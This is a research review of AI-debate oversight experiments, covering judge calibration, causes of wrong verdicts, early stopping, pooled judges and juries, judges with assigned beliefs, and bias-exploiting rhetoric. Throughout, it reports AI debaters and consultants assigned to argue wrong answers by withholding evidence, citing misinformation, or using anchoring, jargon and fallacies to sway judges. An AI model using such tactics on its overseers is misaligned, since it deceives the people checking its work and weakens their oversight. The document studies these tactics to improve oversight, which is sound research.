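Judges of AI debates scored about −1.0 with 78% accuracy, so they must have reported the wrong levels of confidence. A judge who always said 78% and was right 78% of the time would score −0.76. A calibrated judge who varied its confidence would do at least as well, because separating easy cases from hard ones cannot lower the average score. A judge with the same accuracy who always said 95% would score −1.01, almost exactly the actual score. In all four conditions, judges scored lower than they would have by always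 reporting their average accuracy, by 0.13 points in human debate and by 0.21 to 0.25 in the others.

This is an inference from averages, and other patterns of confidence could produce the same score. A judge who always said 50% would also average −1, regardless of accuracy. General underconfidence is an unlikely explanation, because the calibration plots show that judges were overconfident when they reported high confidence. A few extreme errors could account for most of the lost points. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence scores −6.64, so nine of them would account for about 60 of the 88 points that judges lost over the 87 AI debates.

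Michael and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen transcripts, five from each condition. In 12 of them, the judge's final verdict had 99% confidence, and 11 of those 12 verdicts were right. Two other verdicts in the sample were wrong, one at 90% confidence and one at 80%.

Some of these numbers probably did not reflect what the judge believed. In one debate, a judge gave 99% to the right answer while complaining that the debate had taken too long and that the other debater's emojis were annoying, and added that this debater might be the honest one anyway. In a consultancy, a judge reported 98% confidence after remarking that the consultant could have left out key evidence. That verdict was also right, but neither judge had grounds for such confidence. The log score rewards honest reporting only if judges care about it, and in this study it determined only their ranking, not their pay.

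### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every wrong verdict given after a human debate or human consultancy and labelled each with one or more causes. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy.

| Cause | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
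| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Faulty question or answer | 13% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The most common cause of wrong verdicts in debate was that the honest debater failed to use available evidence. This could easily make a judge overconfident if the judge took the lack of a counterexample as proof. A judge who overlooked a clear argument could also become overconfident, because the debate would seem more one-sided than it was. However, the researchers did not break down confidence by cause, so the link between these mistakes and high confidence is only plausible.

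The transcripts suggest that judges also give too much weight to exposed falsehoods. In a debate about whether an officer trusted a woman called Evelyn or had manipulated her, the debater arguing for the right answer lied about who had shot another character, and the opponent pointed this out. The judge had put 75% on the right answer two rounds earlier and ended at 99% on the wrong one. In another debate, the debater arguing for the right answer misread where some emeralds were hidden and admitted the mistake. The judge called it a second lie and went from 50% to 90% on the wrong answer, while noting that neither side had proved its interpretation.

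Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters can make mistakes, but their judges usually punished obvious lies anyway. Michael and colleagues expect punishing lies to become more useful as debaters improve. When debaters are imperfect, an exposed error shows that one claim is false and that the debater is careless or dishonest, which is rarely enough to justify 99% confidence in the other answer.

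In consultancy, slightly over half of the wrong verdicts came from judges failing to extract evidence that a dishonest consultant was hiding. Judges sometimes suspected this. In one consultancy about why a Russian spy had sold arms to Cubans, the consultant argued for the wrong answer through 11 rounds. The judge finally accepted it with only 60% confidence, worried that the consultant was concealing something. The researchers hoped for this kind of graceful failure. In a debate on the same question, the opponent produced a passage showing that the spy had framed the Cubans, and the judge reached the right answer with 99% confidence after three rounds.

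When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges rejected honest advice twice as often as they accepted dishonest advice. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. One judge put 99% on the wrong answer largely because an honest GPT-4 consultant had offered evidence only when asked. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong signal, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts.

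GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it well below people at answering an opponent's arguments. These results are for a 2023 model. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate as language-model debaters became more persuasive.

### Stopping too early

A third of the wrong verdicts in human debate came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides. Since the opening statements are simultaneous, a judge who stops after one round has seen two arguments and no replies. That is close to the one-turn format in which Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. When a judge changes sides and stops, neither debater can answer the judge's new reasoning.

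In one such case, a judge stopped after the opening statements with 70% on the wrong answer. The judge wrote that they would not normally change their mind in the first round but expected no useful follow-up. Michael and colleagues use this debate as an example of a judge deciding too soon and too confidently.

Letting the debaters decide when to stop had not worked either. In pilot debates that ended only when both sides agreed, honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The researchers therefore let the judge decide and kept the penalty for continuing small. A calibrated judge who is 90% confident expects a log score of −0.47, and one who is 92% confident expects −0.40, so even a gain of two percentage points outweighs the 0.05 penalty for another round. Judges still stopped early, perhaps because another round took time and effort in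 addition to the penalty.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse, because judges use their own confidence to decide whether more debate is worthwhile. A judge who is 99% confident in an answer expects a score of −0.08, so another round seems worth the penalty only if it removes most of the remaining doubt. If such judges are right 88% of the time, they actually average −0.81 and have much more to gain from another round than they realize.

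Michael and colleagues propose either requiring at least one extra round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides, or raising the reward for correct verdicts. If an extra round had corrected all eight premature errors, accuracy in human debate would have risen from 84% to 90%. But extra rounds might also lead some judges to abandon right answers.

The researchers also looked for early stopping only in debates that went wrong, so the case for the rule lacks a comparison with right verdicts. In two of the 20 randomly chosen transcripts, the judge stopped after one round with 99% confidence and was right. If a quarter of the right verdicts also came after one round, early stopping would not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Randomly assigning some judges to an extra round would show whether the extra round improves accuracy, and whether it lowers confidence in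 wrong answers or only gives judges time to become surer of them.

### Limits of the evidence

Human debate produced 24 wrong verdicts, so each one accounts for about four percentage points in the list of causes, and the 8% for last-minute swings represents two debates. The two best judges made no mistakes in 36 human debates, so all 24 errors came from the other 118 debates, in which accuracy was 80%. A calibration figure for the whole group can therefore hide large differences between judges. The same stated confidence may have been much more reliable from some judges than from others.

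Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023 and the AI debaters in July, several months after the human debates began, and the participants changed over that period. Differences among judges do not seem to explain human debate's advantage in accuracy, which remained barely significant after the researchers adjusted for them (p = 0.0487), but that test did not cover calibration. Participants had more time to learn how far to trust human debaters than human consultants or GPT-4, which may have contributed to the better calibration in human debate.

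Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may also have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. In one of the randomly chosen debates, the dishonest debater spent the entire second speech asking for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the study, but the format gave debaters little room for them.

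*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, which describes later pilots in which people who could not program judged arguments about code, says an experiment is valid only if dishonest consultants can often fool the judge. The human consultants on QuALITY stories came much closer to meeting this condition than GPT-4 did. The same test does not work for dishonest debaters, because a low success rate could mean either that debate exposes lies or that the debaters lied badly. The 88% accuracy of the most confident verdicts could therefore fall if the dishonest debaters were more skilled, unless the honest debaters improved as well.

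## Human judges reading debates between language models

Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the same kind of stories between November 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, replaced the human debaters. It wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. In the main test, 21 paid judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, and they were underconfident in debates.

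Every debate had three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time, with up to 150 words each per round, and a consultant had up to 300. In the *static* version, the judge read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant. In the *interactive* version, the judge could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. Judges explained each verdict in writing and reported their confidence in five-point steps from 55% to 95%, so they could not answer 50%.

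### Choosing and training the judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, at $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges answered 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped nine judges who often disagreed with the others or explained their verdicts badly. They did not use accuracy to decide whom to drop, because an overseer would not have the answers to hard questions. When they later ranked the judges by accuracy, the order was much the same as when ranked by agreement.

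Teaching judges to report their real confidence was harder. During training, judges saw a score based on squared error, which rewards honest reporting, but many thought the best way to raise it was to always claim the highest confidence. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence, and paid them to spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting website Metaculus.

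The judges then gave 2,362 verdicts in seven smaller experiments over five weeks. Each judge gave about 110, whereas participants in the study by Michael and colleagues judged about 22 sessions each. But Khan's judges never learned which of these 2,362 verdicts were right.

### Accuracy and confidence

Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The advantage of debate over consultancy was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, which surprised the researchers because judges in interactive debates can ask questions to direct the debate towards whatever is still in doubt.

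Judges also had lower Brier scores in debate, which Khan and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. This is weak evidence by itself, because the Brier score also falls as accuracy rises. A perfectly calibrated judge who always reported 88% confidence, and so was right 88% of the time, would score 0.106, while one who always reported 78% would score 0.172. The calibration plots are better evidence, and they also show judges closer to calibration in debates than in consultancies.

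Judges were right about ten percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies, but on average they were only slightly more confident. An overseer who saw only the confidence ratings would therefore have had little sign that consultancies produced almost twice as many wrong verdicts. Accuracy and Brier scores also varied more between judges in consultancies, mainly because some judges handled dishonest consultants much better than others.

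### Setting aside the unsure verdicts

An overseer who discarded every static-debate verdict below 75% confidence would have kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so roughly a third of the wrong verdicts had confidence of at least 75%.

| Per 100 static debates (approximate) | Confidence of 75% or more | Confidence below 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 65 | 35 | 100 |
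| Right | 61.1 | 26.9 | 88 |
| Wrong | 3.9 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Error rate | 6% | 23% | 12% |

Judges were wrong with at least 75% confidence in about 3.9% of all verdicts, roughly a third of their errors. Verdicts rejected for falling below that confidence were wrong about 23% of the time, nearly four times as often as those kept, so judges had some sense of when they might be wrong.

These figures come from rounded percentages, and rounding alone could put the confident share of errors anywhere from 28% to 37% and the error rate among rejected verdicts anywhere from 21% to 26%. If the four protocols had equal shares of the 953 verdicts, there were about 240 static debates, and only about nine ended in a wrong verdict with at least 75% confidence. With so few errors, the true error rate above the threshold could plausibly be between 3% and 11%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because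 the same judges and questions recur in the data.

The calculation also confirms that the judges were underconfident. Their confidence in the rejected verdicts was between 55% and 70%, so calibrated judges would have got 30% to 45% of them wrong, but these judges got about 23% wrong. Their average confidence in the verdicts above the threshold was between 75% and 95%, and 94% of those verdicts were right, so on average they were at most about one point overconfident. They could still have been somewhat overconfident at 95% if their verdicts at 75% to 90% were unusually accurate.

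Sending the rejected verdicts to an expert would catch about two-thirds of the errors by reviewing about a third of the debates, whereas reviewing the same number at random would catch only a third. The expert would still confirm more than three right answers for each error found. If the expert is always right, reviewing the rejected verdicts is worthwhile when catching an error is worth more than about four reviews. Reviewing the others as well would be worthwhile only if catching an error were worth more than about 17.

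### Pooling several judges

Each question had four to eight verdicts under each protocol, so Khan and colleagues could test ways of combining them. They tried a simple majority, the most confident judge's verdict, and two methods that weight votes by confidence. Every method improved accuracy under every protocol. Weighting by confidence worked best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

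In the simplest weighted method, the overseer adds the probabilities that the judges gave to each answer. Suppose two judges put 55% on the wrong answer and a third puts 95% on the right one. A majority vote picks the wrong answer, but the right answer has the higher total, 1.85 against 1.15. Weighting helps only if judges tend to be more confident when they are right. A judge who made many errors at 95% would outvote colleagues who were correctly unsure.

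The improvement suggests that most errors were specific to individual verdicts and not caused by the questions themselves. If six judges were each right 88% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right 98.6% of the time. The experiment's best result, 98% with six votes, is close to that. But with only 47 questions, 98% means about one wrong answer and 95% means about two.

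Every judge read a newly generated debate, even when several judges had the same question. Pooling six verdicts therefore combined six judges and six debates. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling helped by cancelling out judges' mistakes or by giving the honest debater more chances to find good evidence. If the second effect is larger, pooling verdicts from six people who read the same transcript would help much less. Having several judges read each of several transcripts would separate the two effects.

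Pooling verdicts keeps every question but costs several times as much as using one judge with a confidence threshold, which reaches 94% accuracy by discarding a third of the questions. Pooled verdicts also need a new measure of confidence, because averaging the judges' probabilities would make underconfident judges look even more underconfident as a group. If six judges each report 75% confidence and each is independently right 88% of the time, their average confidence is still 75%, although their joint verdict is right almost every time.

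### What caused the wrong verdicts

Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation, and the relevant parts of the story for all 161 wrong verdicts. If debates and consultancies were about equally common, roughly 57 of these verdicts came from debates and 104 from consultancies. One verdict can have several causes.

| Cause | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
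| Honest debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% | – |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Right answer was only implied in the story | 14% | 4% |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 9% | 1% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 5% | 3% |
| Judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 4% | 3% |
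| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |

In two-thirds of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater chose its quotations badly. It often left out a passage from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved a claim by the opponent, and it tended to repeat quotations from earlier rounds. As in Michael's study, such omissions could easily lead to confident errors, but the published analysis does not break down the causes of wrong verdicts by how confident the judges were.

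Only about two of the wrong debate verdicts came from judges choosing an answer by accident, but such errors can be confident. A judge who means to put 95% on the right answer but enters it for the other one records a wrong verdict at 95% confidence. Checking the number against the judge's written explanation would prevent this, though better arguments would not.

Only 9% of the wrong verdicts, or about five debates, came from debates that were hard to follow. This category is the closest in the list to an obfuscated argument. The debaters had little opportunity to build one in three rounds of 150-word speeches about a short story.

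### Why these judges were not overconfident

Michael and colleagues found their judges overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more, with every kind of debater and consultant. In debates between people, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk comparing the two experiments, Michael (2024) described Khan's judges as reasonably calibrated, saying "at least they're not overconfident". The results conflict only at the top of the scale, since below 90%, Michael's judges of human debates also tended to be right more often than their stated confidence implied.

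The 95% limit on reported confidence explains at most part of the difference between Khan's judges and Michael's, who could report 99%. The limit makes some verdicts look less overconfident, because a judge who is 99% sure has to report 95%. But Michael's most confident verdicts would still have been seven points overconfident at 95%. The limit also can't explain why Khan's judges were underconfident between 55% and 70%. The ban on answering 50% would have pushed them toward overconfidence, because a judge with no idea had to claim at least 55%.

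Selection probably helped, because dropping the weaker judges raises a group's accuracy without changing how confident the remaining judges are, which makes overconfidence less likely. In Michael's study, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of human debates, so they would probably have looked less overconfident than the whole group, although picking the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates this effect. Khan's judges also seem to have made fewer mistakes of their own. Reliance on a false intuition contributed to 5% of their wrong debate verdicts, compared with 29% in Michael's study, though the two teams may have applied the label differently.

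The effect of the calibration training is harder to assess, because Khan and colleagues do not report the judges' calibration before and after it. Michael's judges also had help with calibration. Their screen showed the score they would get if each answer were right, and they saw the correct answer at the end of every session. Khan's judges had no such feedback after their first week. This may have kept them underconfident, since they could not learn that they were right in 88% of debates.

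Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly to stop judges from ending a debate too early, which had contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts in Michael's human debates. Letting judges decide when to stop can also inflate their confidence. If a judge's confidence changes with each speech and the judge stops when it is high, the final number is likely to be a temporary peak. A fixed length records the judge's confidence after the third round, whether it is high or low. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the preliminary experiments, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. People who want more evidence are likely to report lower confidence. But early stopping can't fully explain judges' overconfidence, because Michael's calibration plots include the turns after which judges chose to continue and still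 show overconfidence at the highest confidence levels.

Michael's judges were still overconfident at the top of the confidence scale when copies of GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The debaters' skill may matter, though, because Khan's judges were less accurate in a further experiment with weaker models.

Khan's debaters may also have been poor liars. Models trained to be honest and helpful often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers repeatedly rewrote the instructions to discourage this. They warn that concessions inflate accuracy because they reveal the correct answer to the judge. A judge who expects a skilled liar but faces a weak one will be right more often than expected, and so underconfident. If that happened here, the underconfidence could disappear as dishonest debaters improve. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive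 models.

Cleaner questions may also explain some of the difference. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had called answerable and unambiguous, and they checked each pair of answers by hand. Faulty questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in Michael's human debates, but Khan's list of causes doesn't include them.

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time. Neither the confidence limit nor the use of language models is a complete explanation, but judge selection, fixed rounds and cleaner questions all remain plausible. The number of rounds is the easiest to test. Researchers could randomly assign the same judges to debates of fixed length and debates they can end themselves.

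### The objection that hidden stories are a narrow test

In an online discussion of the paper by Khan and colleagues, a reader objected that its abstract was overstated. The reader argued that debates about a hidden passage are a narrow test and might have quite different properties from future uses of debate. The reader also understood that there had been negative results on other tasks. Valentine, a co-author, agreed that debate needed testing elsewhere and promised to add caveats to the abstract. One version of the abstract now limits the claim to QuALITY, but the one in the conference paper still does not.

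The team had first tried debate on other tasks. GPT-4 debated itself on ten standard question sets, with another copy as the judge and no hidden text. On nine of the ten, it did worse with a debate than without one. According to Valentine, debate mostly added noise on questions the model could already answer, and on questions it could not answer, the debaters did not know enough to argue well. He did not consider the results strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on it and had not trained the debaters.

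Valentine defended hidden stories as a good test for the time being. Once much stronger models were available, he wanted to see debates without hidden text, with GPT-4 as the judge. He said he would think less of debate if these did not help GPT-4 on tasks where the stronger model was far better. Jiang and colleagues later succeeded with science questions and no hidden text, but they used language models as judges and did not measure the judges' confidence, so their results do not show whether the calibration of Khan's human judges would carry over to such debates.

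The 6% error rate among judgments made with more than 75% confidence may not hold in debates without checkable evidence. In the survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations, which the software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without such checks, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. A judge who trusted invented evidence as much as checked quotations could be just as confident and wrong far more often. An overseer would therefore have to measure the error rate again for debates with any other kind of evidence.

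The judges also had no reason to care which answer about a science-fiction story was true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* instead recruited judges for their existing beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, some mainstream and some sceptical.

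## Human judges with prior beliefs or facing biased rhetoric

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 with firm opinions as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds. The model could cite web pages, including ones with misinformation, but the judge could not open them.

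Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted judges with weaker opinions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 decisions from online participants about ten technologies that few people know well, such as quantum computers and mirror-image biological molecules. Each participant first stated a general belief, usually about whether the technology existed, and then chose between a true and a false statement about a detail of it. Most then read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In one debate, the honest debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and pointed to Concorde's commercial service. The dishonest debater argued that nobody can ban something that does not yet work.

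Neither study gave judges quotations that software had checked against a hidden text, so they had little to go on except the arguments.

### What debate and consultancy did to confidence

In both studies, judges became more accurate after debates and slightly less accurate after consultancies. The third row of the table is calculated from the published accuracy.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
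|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims: accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Brier score from always reporting the average accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| Technology claims: accuracy | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Technology claims: mean confidence (0–100) | 58.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 73.4 |

After consultancy, judges' Brier score on COVID-19 claims was much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Their accuracy had hardly changed, so the poor score came from their confidence. Before consultancy, their score was 0.029 worse than if they had always reported their average accuracy as their confidence, and afterwards it was 0.095 worse. With debate, this gap shrank from 0.039 to 0.021. Debate therefore improved calibration as well as accuracy, although judges remained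 overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

The technology judges showed the same pattern. Their mean confidence was 17 points above their accuracy before debate and 10 points above it afterwards. In consultancy, the gap grew from 6 points to 25.

Both studies asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and a judge could choose an answer and rate it at 30. Taken as a probability, that would mean the judge thought the other answer more likely. Some judges probably used the scale to express how sure they felt, so the size of these gaps is less reliable than the direction in which they moved.

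The comparison between protocols has weaknesses too. Rahman's judges all did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were barely more accurate than the full group before reading any arguments, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Carro and colleagues assigned different people to each protocol. Their debate judges improved significantly (p = 0.028) but started from an unusually low accuracy of 41.3%. By the end, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

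Another 89 of Carro's judges read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

According to its abstract, the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports an accuracy advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics.

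### Errors and confidence by prior belief

When judging COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs became 7 percentage points more accurate after debate and 7.5 points less accurate after consultancy. Sceptics became more accurate after both, by 7 points after debate and 5 after consultancy. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The sceptics' changes of mind did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

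Consultancy also made mainstream judges surer of their mistakes. Those who were wrong both before and after became 20.0 points more confident in a consultancy, about twice the 9.9-point increase in a debate. Among sceptics, debate had its clearest effect on those who were right throughout, whose confidence rose by 16.7 points, compared with 10.4 in a consultancy.

Trust in the AI adviser may explain why consultancy harmed mainstream judges most. Rahman and colleagues break down the results by what the consultant argued, from which one can calculate how often judges agreed with it. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges accepted its answer 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. When it was right, the figures were 86% and 82%. Sceptics were therefore somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but a direct test of whether the protocol's effect depended on judges' beliefs was not significant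 (p = 0.13).

Overall, GPT-4o misled judges in 63% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 13% for GPT-4 in Michael's study. A consultant is much harder to catch when it can cite real web pages on a subject full of conflicting claims.

Judges were also less likely to correct a wrong initial answer when they were more confident in it. They corrected it in 62% of debates when their initial confidence was below 40%, but in only 33% when it was at least 70%. A confident wrong verdict may therefore be an error that the judge held before the debate and did not correct.

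Before reading any arguments, judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 were only two to four percentage points more accurate on these claims than sceptics. Carro and colleagues instead wrote each pair of statements so that a general belief would favour one of them. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will doubt that anyone banned them. This makes the effect of a wrong belief much easier to see in their data. Three groups of human judges, 324 people in all, read a debate about the claim they were judging and gave a verdict before any discussion with others. The results below combine the published figures for these groups.

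| General belief at the start | Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Mean confidence after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 181 | 65% | 70% | 69 |
| Wrong | 143 | 28% | 44% | 67 |

Debate helped judges who started with the wrong belief more than those who started with the right one, but they had more room to improve and still did worse than a coin flip. The two groups were almost equally confident, with a mean of about 70. This matched the accuracy of the judges who started with the right belief but was 23 points too high for the others. An overseer who sees only the confidence ratings cannot tell the two groups apart.

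Calibration across the whole group thus depends on how many judges start with the right belief, and Carro and colleagues aimed for about half. If these figures hold on a subject where nine in ten judges start with the wrong belief, judges would be right 47% of the time and still report a confidence of about 67.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the relevant fields checked them. They mark as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but an informed judge could dispute this if "organ" means a working organ.

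### Language models with an assigned belief

Language models could already answer most of the questions about these technologies correctly, so Carro and colleagues assigned them wrong beliefs. They instructed the models at the start of the task to judge as someone who held the general belief, right or wrong, and to change that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Results for four of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025, show how much this mattered.

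| Judge given a wrong belief | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Mean confidence after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 27% | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% | 88 |

Debate made two of these judges even less accurate and corrected only a minority of the others' errors. Confidence fell by 2 to 7 points in every case but was still at least 75. Judges given the correct belief were right at least 93% of the time after debate.

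Discarding low-confidence verdicts would have removed the misinformed judges' correct verdicts first, because these judges tended to be less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A standard test of whether confidence is informative measures how often a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and an uninformative judge scores 50%. In experiments with panels of models, judges given the right belief scored between 83% and 89% after debate, while judges given a wrong belief scored between 10% and 37%. Agreement with the assigned belief added 10.0 points of confidence, while being correct added only 3.5.

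These results may exaggerate how badly a model would judge if it actually held a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction tells a model both to stay in character and to revise its view, so a judge may have reported high confidence to fit the role. When the judges had no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, with a mean confidence of 87, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 96% of the time, with a mean confidence of 97. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% while its mean confidence stayed at 85, although the drop in accuracy was not quite significant.

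Smaller models were also overconfident for other reasons. Carro and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma-3-4B to make it resemble people likely to know about science. Its accuracy then fell during debate from 61.5% to 28.4%, while its confidence stayed at 94. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. When they instead gave Gemma the right belief through an instruction, it was right 95% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first and 29% of the time if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order.

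Rahman and colleagues also gave a model beliefs, with the opposite result. They told GPT-4o to judge as one of their human participants, with that person's age, politics and opinions on COVID-19. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. Opinions about vaccines and masks have little bearing on most of the claims, so the model could hold them and still use what it knew, whereas in Carro's experiment the assigned belief usually determined the answer.

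### Juries

Using several judges is an obvious remedy for the confident errors that one judge's beliefs can produce. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that diverse juries could protect debate from debaters who exploit a judge's systematic mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting their human judges, after the fact, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate.

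By simple majority, 43.1% of the 72 groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after, and the second was the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people. Most of the improvement came from the debate. Weighting the votes got two more groups right than a simple majority did, which is too few to show that weighting by confidence helped.

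The improvement from pooling was also small. Single judges were right about 59% of the time after debate. If judges erred independently, a majority vote of three would be right about 63% of the time, and a majority vote of seven only about 68%. Khan and colleagues found a much larger improvement from pooling, but their single judges were far more accurate, and each read a different debate.

Juries did little to correct mistakes their members shared. With weighted votes, groups were right 86% of the time after debate when most members started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most started with the wrong one. Adding more judges from the same population would make groups that started with a mistaken majority more consistently wrong.

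Discussing a debate raised judges' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Their confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1, and their accuracy did not change significantly, going from 54.3% to 57.1%. An overseer who relied on confidence recorded after such a discussion could mistake agreement or familiarity for evidence.

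Discussion among copies of the same model was worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with one or two members holding the right belief and the rest the wrong one. Judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges with the right belief changed their answer more often than those with the wrong belief (29.3% against 21.1%), even though they had been more confident (81.5 against 78.7). Weighting votes by confidence after such a discussion would be too late to help the judges who had already abandoned the right answer.

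The difference between right and wrong minorities was not significant after correction for the number of tests, so these panels do not establish that wrong answers are more persuasive. Judges did move towards the majority, whether or not it was right. After discussion, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one only 44% of the time with three judges and 48% with seven, so confidence no longer helped to tell them apart.

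Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed. But in panels where most judges had the right belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, which is hard to explain by scoring alone.

Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from five different models and given different demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these panels, minority judges with the right belief abandoned the correct answer in 11.1% of cases, while minority judges with the wrong belief adopted it in 27.8%. In seven-judge panels of identical models, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so either could explain the improvement. They did not test independent voting in mixed panels, although it would be a natural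 choice for an overseer because it combines the diversity that helped the models with the independence that worked best for people.

### Rhetoric aimed at a judge's biases

The way an argument is presented can sway even a judge without strong beliefs. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In six speeches, they presented facts from the story, argued their cases and replied to each other. The judge had not read the story.

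For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a known bias. There were four techniques:

- keeping the judge's attention on the facts presented first, to exploit *anchoring*, the tendency to rely too much on early information
- speaking at greater length
- using professional jargon
- relying on a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma.

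Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict. The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

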